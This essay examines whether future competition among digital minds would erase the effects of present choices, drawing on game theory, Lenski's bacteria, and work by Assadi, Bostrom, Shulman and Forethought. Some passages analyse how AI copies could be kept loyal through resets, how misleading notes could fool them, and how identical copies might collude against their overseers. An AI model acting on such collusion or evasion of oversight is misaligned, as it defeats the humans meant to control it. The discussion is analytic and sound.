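Real firms sometimes pick the wrong standard by mistake or try another one out. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) show that rare random changes of this kind can make the long-run outcome independent of the starting point. If enough actors deviate at once, the population can tip from one convention to another. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time on a single convention that is easy to reach by mistake and hard to leave.

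Suppose 20 firms play the two-standard game every day. Each firm adopts whichever standard would have done better the day before, but has a 1 per cent chance of using the other one by mistake. Moving from B to A takes nine mistakes on one day, because A does better once more than 4/9 of the firms use it. Moving from A to B takes twelve, which is much less likely. Over a long enough period, the firms spend more than a million days on A for every day on B, whichever standard they started on.

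That period may be far too long to matter. If all the firms start on B, the average wait before they move to A is:

| Number of firms | Simultaneous mistakes needed | Average wait if 1% of choices are mistakes | Average wait if 10% are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.6 years | 19 days |
| 10 | 5 | 113,000 years | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 9 | 18 billion years | 46 years |

The longest wait exceeds the age of the universe. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what a large population does over any finite period.

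The wait is much shorter if actors deal only with their neighbours. If the 20 firms form a ring and each trades only with the two beside it, a firm with one neighbour on A prefers A, because half of its trading partners use A, more than the 4/9 required. When two adjacent firms try A on the same day, both keep it, and A spreads to two more firms each day. With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, such a pair appears about once every 500 days, and more often in a larger ring.

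Weidenholzer's (2010) survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains that a convention can spread from a small cluster in this way at a speed that doesn't depend on population size. The layout of the connections matters, though. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that on random networks the time to converge can grow exponentially with the number of players. A digital economy could contain both extremes: a payment system that everyone shares and working habits that spread from firm to firm.

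Chance can lead a population to the worse of two conventions. In the stag hunt, a standard game theory example, hunters do best if they all hunt stag, but anyone can catch a hare alone. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a version in which hunting stag is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the population does it. It takes fewer mistakes to move the population from stag to hare than to move it back, so when mistakes are rare, the hunters spend almost all their time on hare, whatever their history. They are all worse off than if everyone hunted stag.

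The result also depends on how people learn. If hunters copy whoever has been most successful, instead of working out their own best reply, a population may settle on stag. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* reports that in one such model, the population settles on stag only if it is large enough, and otherwise settles on the safer choice.

Weidenholzer describes other objections to these models. Predictions can change with the source of the mistakes, or when someone adds an option that no sensible player would choose. In the example with 20 firms, suppose that users of A still make mistakes 1 per cent of the time but users of B only 0.01 per cent, perhaps because they are more cautious. Leaving B is then far less likely than leaving A, and B becomes the long-run winner.

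Letting actors move between places can help the better convention spread. Those who want to use it can gather in one place, and others then follow. According to Weidenholzer, places that use the worse convention can empty out this way, but if some actors can't move, both conventions may last.

So random change can make premise 2 of the argument true, that there is a single long-run outcome, without making premise 3 true, that present acts cannot change it. The outcome would no longer depend on who led at the start, but it would depend on who deals with whom, how often they experiment and whether they can leave. People today may be able to influence some of these conditions, and if the conditions last, so would the effect.

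### Competition that goes in circles

Carlsmith's doubt about ranking competitors raises the possibility of a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there may be no final winner. When A is common, C spreads at its expense. B then spreads because it beats C, and once B is common, A returns. Male side-blotched lizards in California compete for mates in roughly this way, using three strategies marked by different throat colours.

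In the simplest version, the gain from a win equals the loss from a defeat, and the three shares cycle forever. The starting point determines how wide the swings are and which strategy leads on a given date, but each strategy's share averages a third over time. The long-run averages therefore converge completely, though someone living while C was in charge would not see convergence.

Three strategies can compete in a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If a strategy loses more from a defeat than it gains from a win, the swings in their shares grow until one has almost disappeared, and chance can then eliminate it. If A dies out first, B beats C and takes over, but if B dies out first, C beats A and takes over. The long-run outcome would depend on which strategy happened to die out first, unless someone could reinvent it and restart the cycle. Digital archives would make that easier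 than it is for lizards whose mating strategies cycle this way.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life to see whether it would turn out the same way. He doubted that anything like humans would appear again. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews small-scale versions of this experiment, including Lenski's own, the most extensively studied.

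In 1988 Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population to fresh medium, with a limited supply of glucose as the main food. It freezes samples every 500 generations so researchers can revive the ancestors. By the time of the review, the populations had evolved for more than 65,000 generations. That many generations would take about 1.6 million years for humans and 1,250 years for digital workers replaced every week.

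All 12 populations grew faster, had larger cells and became much fitter than their ancestor. Beneficial mutations occurred in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same point. Most populations ended up with very similar fitness, but small differences persisted. Blount and colleagues take this as a sign that the populations are evolving toward different combinations of genes that no small change can improve. Half the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, and in many, two or more varieties came to coexist.

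The large exception involved citrate, which the medium had always contained but the bacteria could not use for growth when oxygen was present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population gained this ability. Its numbers increased several-fold, and its by-products changed its environment. None of the other 11 populations had gained the ability by 65,000 generations, despite the large benefit.

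To test whether this took only one lucky mutation, Blount and others revived bacteria from 16 points in that population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability reappeared only in populations started from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation must have made it possible.

Later work found that intense competition over glucose had kept the population from using citrate sooner. Using citrate would have been slightly useful even to the original ancestor, but bacteria that could do so would have lost to others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful until further mutations made it slightly useful again. By then, major improvements in glucose use had stopped spreading through the population, so the citrate users survived long enough to improve.

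Lenski's bacteria also provided a direct test of whether selection can erase differences left by history. After 2,000 generations on glucose, researchers took one clone from each population, started three new populations from it and fed them maltose, another sugar. At first, the clones differed greatly in their fitness on maltose. After 1,000 generations, all 36 new populations had similar fitness.

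This is strong evidence that competition can erase an initial disadvantage. But the clones had a common ancestor only 2,000 generations earlier. In the 51 laboratory studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, there tended to be less convergence when the populations were more distantly related or came from more varied environments at the start. In nature, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger.

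Copies of one upload would resemble Lenski's cloned bacteria and might converge quickly if they did the same job. Uploads and AI systems built from scratch might do the same work with very different minds, much as woodpeckers and aye-ayes use different body parts to dig grubs out of wood.

Bacteria are also an imperfect guide because the populations could not trade, copy one another or move to a different flask. A civilisation that saw a rival using a new resource would presumably try to do the same, which would make convergence more likely than it was among the bacteria.

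### Farmers, constitutions and religions

The spread of farming is a clear case of competition overriding people's way of life. Assadi describes thousands of years of fighting over territory, in which hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nearly everyone ended up in a farming society. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it and no one at the time could have organised the whole world to choose otherwise.

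Competition between whole societies can remove a bad convention that no single member could leave. Suppose one country uses standard A and grows by 5 per cent a year, while another uses B and grows by 4 per cent. No firm in the second country gains by switching alone. But after 1,000 years the first country will have grown about 14,000 times as much as the second. If it can take land from its neighbour, it may replace B with A.

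This is the best reply to the two-standard game, but it works only if there are separate societies and at least one uses A. If the whole world were one economy using B, there would be no society using A to outgrow the others. Connecting the world's economies more closely could therefore give early accidents more influence over the long run. The reply also fails if defenders can easily hold their territory, because the slower-growing society then keeps its standard.

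Competition determined how most people got their food, but farming societies still differed in other ways. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico began farming independently, with different crops, and their descendants had different languages, gods and laws.

Assadi cites political constitutions and many features of world religions as evidence that early decisions can last. These persist even though they don't obviously give their followers a competitive advantage. He quotes John Adams, later the second American president, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". So far they have lasted less than 250 years, during a period when rising wealth has left countries plenty of slack.

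Religions are stronger evidence that competition can lead to several outcomes. Christianity and Islam have both lasted for well over a thousand years, and for most of that time most people lived near subsistence and states often fought one another. Some features of these religions may have survived because they helped, for example by encouraging large families or trust among strangers. But selection for useful features doesn't explain why several religions with different doctrines and holy days have survived together. It's more plausible that each is stable where it is common, since people who convert alone may lose their friends and marriage prospects.

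Still, a thousand years is only about 40 human generations. If differences in growth are small, many practices that look permanent may be slowly disappearing. Neither Assadi's constitutions nor the religions have existed long enough to rule this out.

### Rivals as the environment

Digital minds would mostly have to deal with one another, as customers, suppliers, lenders and enemies. Farmers everywhere, by contrast, had to deal with soil and weather, which stayed much the same whatever their neighbours believed. If rivals make up most of each other's environment, the best strategy depends on what the others are doing, and many different combinations of strategies could be stable. One essayist, who gives at least a 30 per cent chance that competition will go on shaping values, uses this to argue that people today could still have a lasting influence.

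Biological history offers some support for the view that competition can lead to several outcomes. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years but still have odd features inherited from distant ancestors. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. The octopus eye evolved separately and has no blind spot. Both eyes work well, and no sequence of small improvements seems to lead from one arrangement to the other.

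The essayist doesn't claim that we can choose which of our features will survive. Our successors might inherit a great deal from us without keeping any particular thing we cared about. In that case, what people do now would still change the long run, but often not in the way they intended.

Several equilibria can arise when an option becomes more attractive as more actors choose it. It isn't enough for each actor's best choice to depend on what rivals do. In the common pasture, the best number of animals for each villager depends on how many the others keep, yet there is only one equilibrium. When the others keep more animals, the grass gets thinner and each villager wants fewer, so the village's total herd tends to return to the same size.

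Languages, legal codes, technical standards and alliances tend to have this positive feedback, while competition for land, energy or customers often has negative feedback. A digital economy would have plenty of both, so the number of possible outcomes is likely to differ from one feature to another. For example, the wage of a worker that anyone can copy might end up the same from every starting point, while the laws governing its work might depend on where the economy started.

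### What full convergence requires

Competition erases all effects of the starting point only if three conditions hold. First, the economy must either have a single attractor, a state it moves towards from every starting point, or undergo enough random change to move between attractors. Second, the process must have enough time. Third, any early division of resources must eventually end, because owners or regions that keep their resources can also keep whatever else they began with.

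Digital technology could make random change either more or less common. Exact copying and the ability to reset minds that have drifted would reduce it. In the example with 20 firms, lowering the mistake rate from 10 to 1 per cent lengthens the average wait from 46 years to 18 billion years. But designers could also try new minds and institutions far more often than happens in nature. Technology that speeds up selection within one equilibrium could trap the economy there unless it also encouraged experiments.

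Actors who can coordinate do not have to wait for chance to change the outcome. If one owner controlled nine of the 20 firms, it could switch them to A on the same day and the rest would follow. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right side of the road on one day in 1967. Coordinated change can free a population from an outcome set by its history, but it also gives a well-placed group the power to choose the next one.

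The time available for convergence is also uncertain. Minds that learn and reproduce quickly could fit many generations into a few years. But if the expansion of the universe eventually puts regions out of one another's reach, any differences that remain at that point will be permanent. Even if competition would eventually erase the early outcome, a process that takes 18 billion years to converge would leave that outcome in place for most of that time, which matters to anyone who cares about those years.

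Ownership can prevent convergence even where one strategy would win every open contest. Suppose settlers divide a galaxy into ten regions that can trade but can't conquer each other, and firms deal mostly within their own region. If standard A begins with more than 4/9 of the firms in six regions and less than that share in the other four, both standards could last indefinitely. The original division of land among owners could last in the same way.

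These conditions are demanding, and probably not every feature of a competitive world meets them. But the opposite claim, that everything depends on history, is no better supported. In the maltose experiment, large initial differences shrank quickly, and farming replaced other ways of life across most of the world.

### Techniques and values

Competing societies are most likely to converge on techniques that make a large difference to success and are easy for rivals to copy or take over. Farming, efficient computer hardware and cheap energy production are examples. A society that rejected such techniques would fall behind, whatever its starting point.

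The case for a single outcome is weaker for values, because different values can produce the same performance. Selection would not favour a contented digital worker over an equally productive frightened one, unless the fear affected its costs or reliability.

A value can survive even if it puts its holders at some disadvantage. Suppose traders who follow a strict code of honesty deal only with others who follow it, and the code costs each of them 2 per cent of their income. Where nearly everyone follows the code, a trader who abandons it saves the 2 per cent but loses most customers. A population that began without the code might never adopt it, because the first traders to follow it would lose income and have few others to deal with. Power-maximising values are a harder case, because their holders may gain an advantage whatever others do. If they do, other values would not last long, even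 if nearly everyone held them at the start.

Lenski's populations had nearly the same fitness on glucose, but Blount and colleagues report that they differed considerably on other foods. Civilisations might likewise behave very similarly under pressure and then use their resources quite differently once it eased. However, Assadi warns that competition can also change what actors want. Even if someone later gained the power to stop the competition, what they did next would reflect the values it had given them.

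## What could prevent or end competition

Because competition can change values, it matters how soon anything stops it. Assadi thinks three conditions could. A world government could forbid practices that would otherwise spread because they are competitive. With strong coordination, several powers could agree to forbid them. With a strong defensive advantage, each power could ignore rivals that adopt them.

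### World government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. Assadi's world government would hold that monopoly everywhere, including any settlements in space. Today's international bodies fall well short of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has no armed force of its own. If such bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government.

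Competition could end if national elites gradually handed over power. Assadi cites Hanson's suggestion that these elites are merging into a single global one, and points to the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. A new ideology could also end competition. In 600 AD, someone wondering whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought about the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

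The largest units of human organisation have grown from bands to cities to empires, and Bostrom thinks a singleton would be the logical end of this trend. Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The last step may also be harder than the earlier ones, because many states united partly against a common enemy and a world state would have none.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

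Competition could also end if one country conquered the others, or grew so much larger than them that it could dominate without conquest. The industrial revolution began in Britain and, by Assadi's figures, raised its share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 per cent.

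That seems too high. Britain's output rose from about 1 per cent of everyone else's to about 18 per cent, which is a 17-fold increase. The same increase would take a country from 15 per cent of world output to about 76 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, its output would have to grow more than a hundredfold relative to everyone else's. Even that might not be enough for conquest, because a coalition producing the other 5 per cent could have nuclear weapons. Several countries might also speed up at nearly the same time, as Assadi acknowledges.

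Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate by economic growth alone. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But once machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more machine workers, which then produce more output, so larger economies may grow faster. Suppose an economy's annual growth rate, in per cent, always equals its output, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1:

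| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so physical limits would have to interrupt this kind of growth.

Countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, so the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Forethought estimates that the United States alone would have about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain. That estimate uses an eightfold rise for Britain, well below what Assadi's figures imply, so all these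 numbers are rough.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. The most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Forethought's main doubt is that followers can copy new technologies by taking products apart, while leaders have to invent them. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are also outside the leading country, so its AI companies would have good reason to build new machines abroad.

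Members of such a bloc might worry about being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might reassure the members, and a single country wouldn't have this problem if its government could stop regions from breaking away.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a leader could also gain by claiming resources in space. A country with 60 per cent of world output that took 60 per cent of the solar system would only make its existing lead permanent. It would gain much more if a slight lead let it take nearly everything, but Forethought is unsure whether a slight lead would be enough.

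All this requires growth far faster than any in history, and most economists don't expect AI to cause it. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Damon Binder, a researcher who has argued that AI will set off an industrial explosion. A forum user who reposted the interview thought Binder's work showed that such an explosion was possible but did little to show how likely it was.

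### Short leads in AI

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution and reports that some countries clearly lead in investment, performance and adoption. It describes an American policy of seeking dominance partly by exporting technology. If Forethought is right about copying, exports earn the leader money but also help other countries keep up, while export controls on chips reduce the leader's revenue and make it harder for others to keep up.

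Rivals have copied AI advances quickly so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in 2025, by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of performance against computing power, and Forethought thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A company whose lead can be copied this way earns extra sales while the lead lasts but gains no lasting control over land, energy or factories.

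Short leads could matter more if progress became much faster. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Forethought's article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic argued that at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress, while human engineers would still need months to copy a product. The article's author replied that rivals would have AI too, if somewhat worse, and that the leader might also need help from companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. But the author agreed that a country could outgrow the rest if it controlled more than half of the world's useful machinery before the others caught up. A short lead in AI would therefore decide the long-run outcome only if factories and robots could multiply within months.

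### Loyal copies

A country that outgrew all the others would still have to govern a very large territory. One reader of Hanson's blog argued that agency costs explain why no empire has ever covered the world and no company has driven out all its competitors. Agency costs are the losses when people who act for someone else pursue their own aims. Large companies attract people who live off the revenue without adding to it, and attempts to get rid of them also drive out people with speculative ideas. An emperor can't rely on a distant governor to work hard for the empire and can't watch everyone.

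Suppose each manager can supervise ten people, and each level of management loses a tenth of the ruler's purpose. A workshop of ten people has one level and keeps 90 per cent of that purpose, while an empire with ten million officials has seven levels and keeps 48 per cent. If each level lost only a hundredth, the empire would keep 93 per cent, so its size would be little disadvantage.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how uploads could reduce these losses. A government would test one upload's loyalty thoroughly, save its state and make as many copies as it needed. It would delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the saved state, so that no copy had time to change its views. Billions of copies could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. They could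 enforce a ban on dangerous weapons, a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

The scheme needs minds that accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people would regard being replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Selection could then make such minds common. A company whose workers accept deletion can start every task with a copy saved when the worker was most alert, which might make its workers several times as productive. If wages barely cover running costs, workers who refuse deletion could not compete.

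In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that any of this would produce an organisation the size of the world. In both nature and human society, values are more uniform on small scales than on large ones, as in a firm compared with a nation. He suspects that values are hard to keep uniform in a large system because parts that adapt to different conditions may come to want different things. Copies sent to learn different trades might be impossible to merge back into one mind, and the copy with the best average performance might be worse at every job than a specialist. An organisation that relied on one saved mind would therefore innovate less.

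Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits more efficiently. Before anyone copies it, an upload can agree to the terms on which each copy will live and end. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate a little more easily, but he expects this to make organisations only somewhat larger.

An inspector that starts every morning from the same saved state can follow a six-month investigation only by reading notes, and whoever writes the notes can mislead it. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what it needs, but the new state would also need testing. Because the copies are identical, a trick that fools one would probably fool them all. And copies that never betray one another could still act together against the ruler who employs them.

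Even if the method works, rivals can use it too. Perfectly loyal officials would lower agency costs and allow each power to grow larger, but this would not by itself reduce the number of powers.

### Agreements among several powers

Assadi's second condition doesn't require a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each licence holder moved along one spot every day, and the fishers themselves enforced the rules. States have also sometimes cooperated without a ruler, as when they limited the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

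Fishers can easily see who is in the wrong spot, but rival powers often know much less about one another. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the first expects to gain 50 from a war and the second 30, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70. But if the first thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning and the second thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, the first will demand at least 65 and the second at least 50. These demands add up to more than 100, so no division can satisfy both.

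Sharing what they know would solve this problem, but it can be dangerous. The United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually help, and so might reliable lie detectors. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident about which effect will be larger.

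Even states that agree on the facts may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose the two states divide the territory 60–40, and the extra land raises the first state's chance of winning a later war to 85 per cent. The second state would then expect to gain only 5 from fighting, so the first could demand nearly everything. If the second foresees this, it does better to fight now, while it can still expect to gain 30.

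One solution is for each state to deposit money that it loses if it breaks the agreement. In the example, the first state could gain up to 35 by breaking it, so its deposit would have to be larger than that. Deposits work less well when the stakes are higher, because a state that expected to conquer the whole world, including whoever held the deposit, would have little reason to worry about losing it.

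Rivals might instead jointly build machines, which Assadi calls "treaty bots", to enforce their agreements. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition for writing harmless-looking programs that misbehave, showed how hard this can be. Contestants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its weapons.

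Shulman proposes joint inspection teams of uploads, including copies of each power's own trusted officials. Any member could raise the alarm independently. The teams could send only short, public messages, and regular resets would erase what they had learned, so a country could let them in without much fear of spying. Members would also watch one another, which jointly built software can't do by itself. But somebody would have to build the hardware they run on, and the other side would have to trust it.

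Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they will keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand and control their own workings little better than we do our brains.

Agreement is easier if the parties have less to fight about. Rich people usually gain less from each extra unit of wealth, so a much richer world might have less reason to risk a war. That depends on human psychology, though, and competition may favour values that make their holders always want more power. Moral disagreements might also shrink as people learn more about what works, or if there are moral truths that anyone can discover.

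Agreements can also stop competition at one level but not at another. Another reader of Hanson's blog argued that the norm against conquest since 1945 has allowed badly run states to survive. If unlimited population growth made most people poor, a state that controlled its own growth would have more to spend on defence or expansion, and might then spread its policy by conquest. A treaty that prevented conquest would also prevent the policy from spreading this way.

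### Defence

The sea protected the Andamanese islanders, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering, until people elsewhere built better ships. Defenders who rely on the current state of technology can lose their advantage through inventions they can't control.

Inventions meant for defence can make conquest easier. If only one nuclear power could block missiles, it could use its own weapons without fear of retaliation.

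Cosmic expansion might give more durable protection once it has separated groups of galaxies. But that is tens of billions of years away, and a growth advantage of a tenth of a percentage point could decide within about 10,000 years which values prevail. The expansion would preserve whatever had reached each group by the time they separated, and competition could continue within each group.

People who plan to compete first and spend later would have to put off consumption until they are safe, and Assadi doesn't know whether they would do so. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the paper, adds that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

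### Whether only a singleton would work

Bostrom argues that if competition leads to disaster by default, only a singleton can prevent it. He thinks trying to stop highly competitive minds from arising would fail, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. Keeping new competitive minds from appearing might require a static society with no experiments.

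He therefore suggests changing the financial incentives. He prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because outsourcing could then continue where it is most useful. In the earlier example, a digital worker that spends one hour in ten on music has to charge 11 per cent more than one that never stops. A 12 per cent tax on the output of non-stop workers would make the musical worker cheaper. But a country that employed only musical workers would produce 10 per cent less than a neighbour with the same hardware and no tax. A government that expected to fall behind might abolish the tax before its country lost anything.

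Assadi's list seems to offer more options than Bostrom's, partly because Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include much of what Assadi calls strong coordination.

Defence is a more substantial difference, because a country that no one could invade could keep its tax on non-stop work whatever its neighbours did. Bostrom doubts that such a country could hold out indefinitely, and even if it did, he would count the resources its rivals claimed in space as a loss. So whether a strong defence is enough depends on whether the aim is to preserve some good societies or to make good use of most of the universe.

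Like Assadi, Bostrom recognises the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny, and he does not conclude that people should start building a singleton now.

### The lower bound

Written out, Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future is:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

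If each probability on the right is 0.6, the bound is about 22 per cent. Allowing for a 20 per cent chance of extinction or AI takeover lowers it to about 17 per cent. Three equal probabilities would each have to be less than about 0.22 to bring the original bound below 1 per cent. Someone who dismisses the possibility therefore has to be very confident that a particular condition fails, or fairly confident that each of the three does.

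The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the earlier failures. If technology favours deception, for instance, a world government and a reliable treaty would both be harder to achieve. Suppose each condition, considered separately, has a 60 per cent chance of being absent. If the three are independent, the chance that all are absent is 22 per cent, but if they are always absent together, it is 60 per cent.

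The product is only a lower bound because meeting a condition lets humanity choose but doesn't guarantee that it will. A world government could prohibit practices that nobody wants, but its rulers might prefer growth above all else or leave markets unregulated. Several powers might be able to coordinate but never do so, and a well-defended society might copy its rivals anyway. If humanity used its freedom to choose only half the time, the 22 per cent would rise to 0.216 + 0.784 × 0.5, or about 61 per cent.

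Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that to choose their future, people would have to understand what their actions will mean millions of years from now, which is impossible today and may always be. He also expects future people will probably find their way of life reasonable, however it came about. Their approval would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had chosen it.

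## How far present choices can shape a low-competition world

Humanity might escape strong competition through a world government, lasting agreements or a strong defensive advantage. Present choices can then shape what follows only if the outcome is still open, people alive now can affect it, and the effect lasts. Weak competition helps to keep the outcome open, but it doesn't guarantee that people alive now can affect it or that their effect will last. In the earlier example of an emperor of the world whose heirs wanted forests and then war games, the outcome is open and a tutor at court might change it, but only for one reign.

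### How effects wash out

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) models how influence over the future fades. If reformers win a good constitution, their success makes a difference until what he calls a nullifying event, after which the state of the world no longer depends on what they did. For example, a revolution might abolish the constitution, or a later movement might arise that would have won the same constitution anyway.

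If nullifying events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that an effect survives for t years is e^(−rt), and its expected life is 1/r years.

| Yearly chance of a nullifying event | Expected life of the effect | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% | almost zero |
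| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% | almost zero |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

If an improvement is worth the same amount every year until it is lost, and r is its constant annual rate of loss, its total expected value is proportional to 1/r. Making it ten times as durable therefore makes it ten times as valuable. Durability matters far more if civilisation is expanding, because settlers who spread in all directions at a constant speed reach a number of stars that grows roughly with the cube of time. If the improvement's yearly value grows in proportion to the number of stars, its total expected value is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, and making it ten times as durable makes it about 10,000 times as valuable.

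In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the published version of the paper, Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health with spending it to prevent human extinction. He assumes that the money would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by about two in a hundred trillion. If humanity eventually settles other stars, preventing extinction has the higher expected value as long as r is below about 0.000135, meaning that the effect is expected to last at least 7,400 years. He says the model could also apply to lasting improvements in political institutions or moral values. But institutions have usually been much easier to undo than extinction, so r is probably higher for them.

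Nobody knows r, the yearly chance that an effect ends, and the effect's expected life depends heavily on optimistic guesses about it. If r has a 90 per cent probability of being 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent probability of being one in a million, the expected life is about 101,000 years, and the less likely possibility accounts for 99 per cent of it. By the same arithmetic, a tiny probability of an even more durable effect could outweigh everything else. Tarsney thinks the case for putting the far future first may depend on accepting this kind of reasoning.

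Some changes have lasting benefits even if nothing they created survives. For example, the quality of a society's laws might go up or down by one step each century, with equal probability. A reform that raises it by one step today would then raise its expected level by one step in every later century, even after every law passed today has disappeared. But the gain would fade if something kept pulling the quality of the laws back towards a fixed level.

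### Storing values and enforcing them

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could make some effects last extremely long. They assume that AI systems can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and that a dominant institution, such as a world government, has economic and military power nobody can challenge.

The institution must first preserve a record of its goals. Writing preserves only a little of what people think, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an uploaded founder, or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders.

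Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong when the institution checks it. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and with five, about once in 100 million. A fire could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep them in many places.

Stored values have no effect unless someone acts on them, so the institution would give every essential job to loyal copies, much as in Shulman's scheme for uploads. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

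The institution might also assign an AI guard to every citizen. In 2022, renting hardware that could probably match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, guards for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, they would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Prices have fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and at those rates this would take between 12 and 39 years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, because the institution mainly has to stop people from building powerful weapons, forming a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

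It may be harder to keep the AI systems loyal as they learn. Error correction can't stop a mind from changing its goals in response to new information that it has processed correctly. The institution could reset its workers regularly, as Shulman suggests. For an important decision, it could also start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the problem differently to each and let them compare their conclusions. If a philosophical argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could forbid that argument. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. If the AI systems were conscious, this testing and resetting might do them great harm.

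Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure that an institution could prevent every kind of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They argue only that such stability is feasible, and do not claim that anyone will choose it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

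### Lasting rulers and loyal citizens

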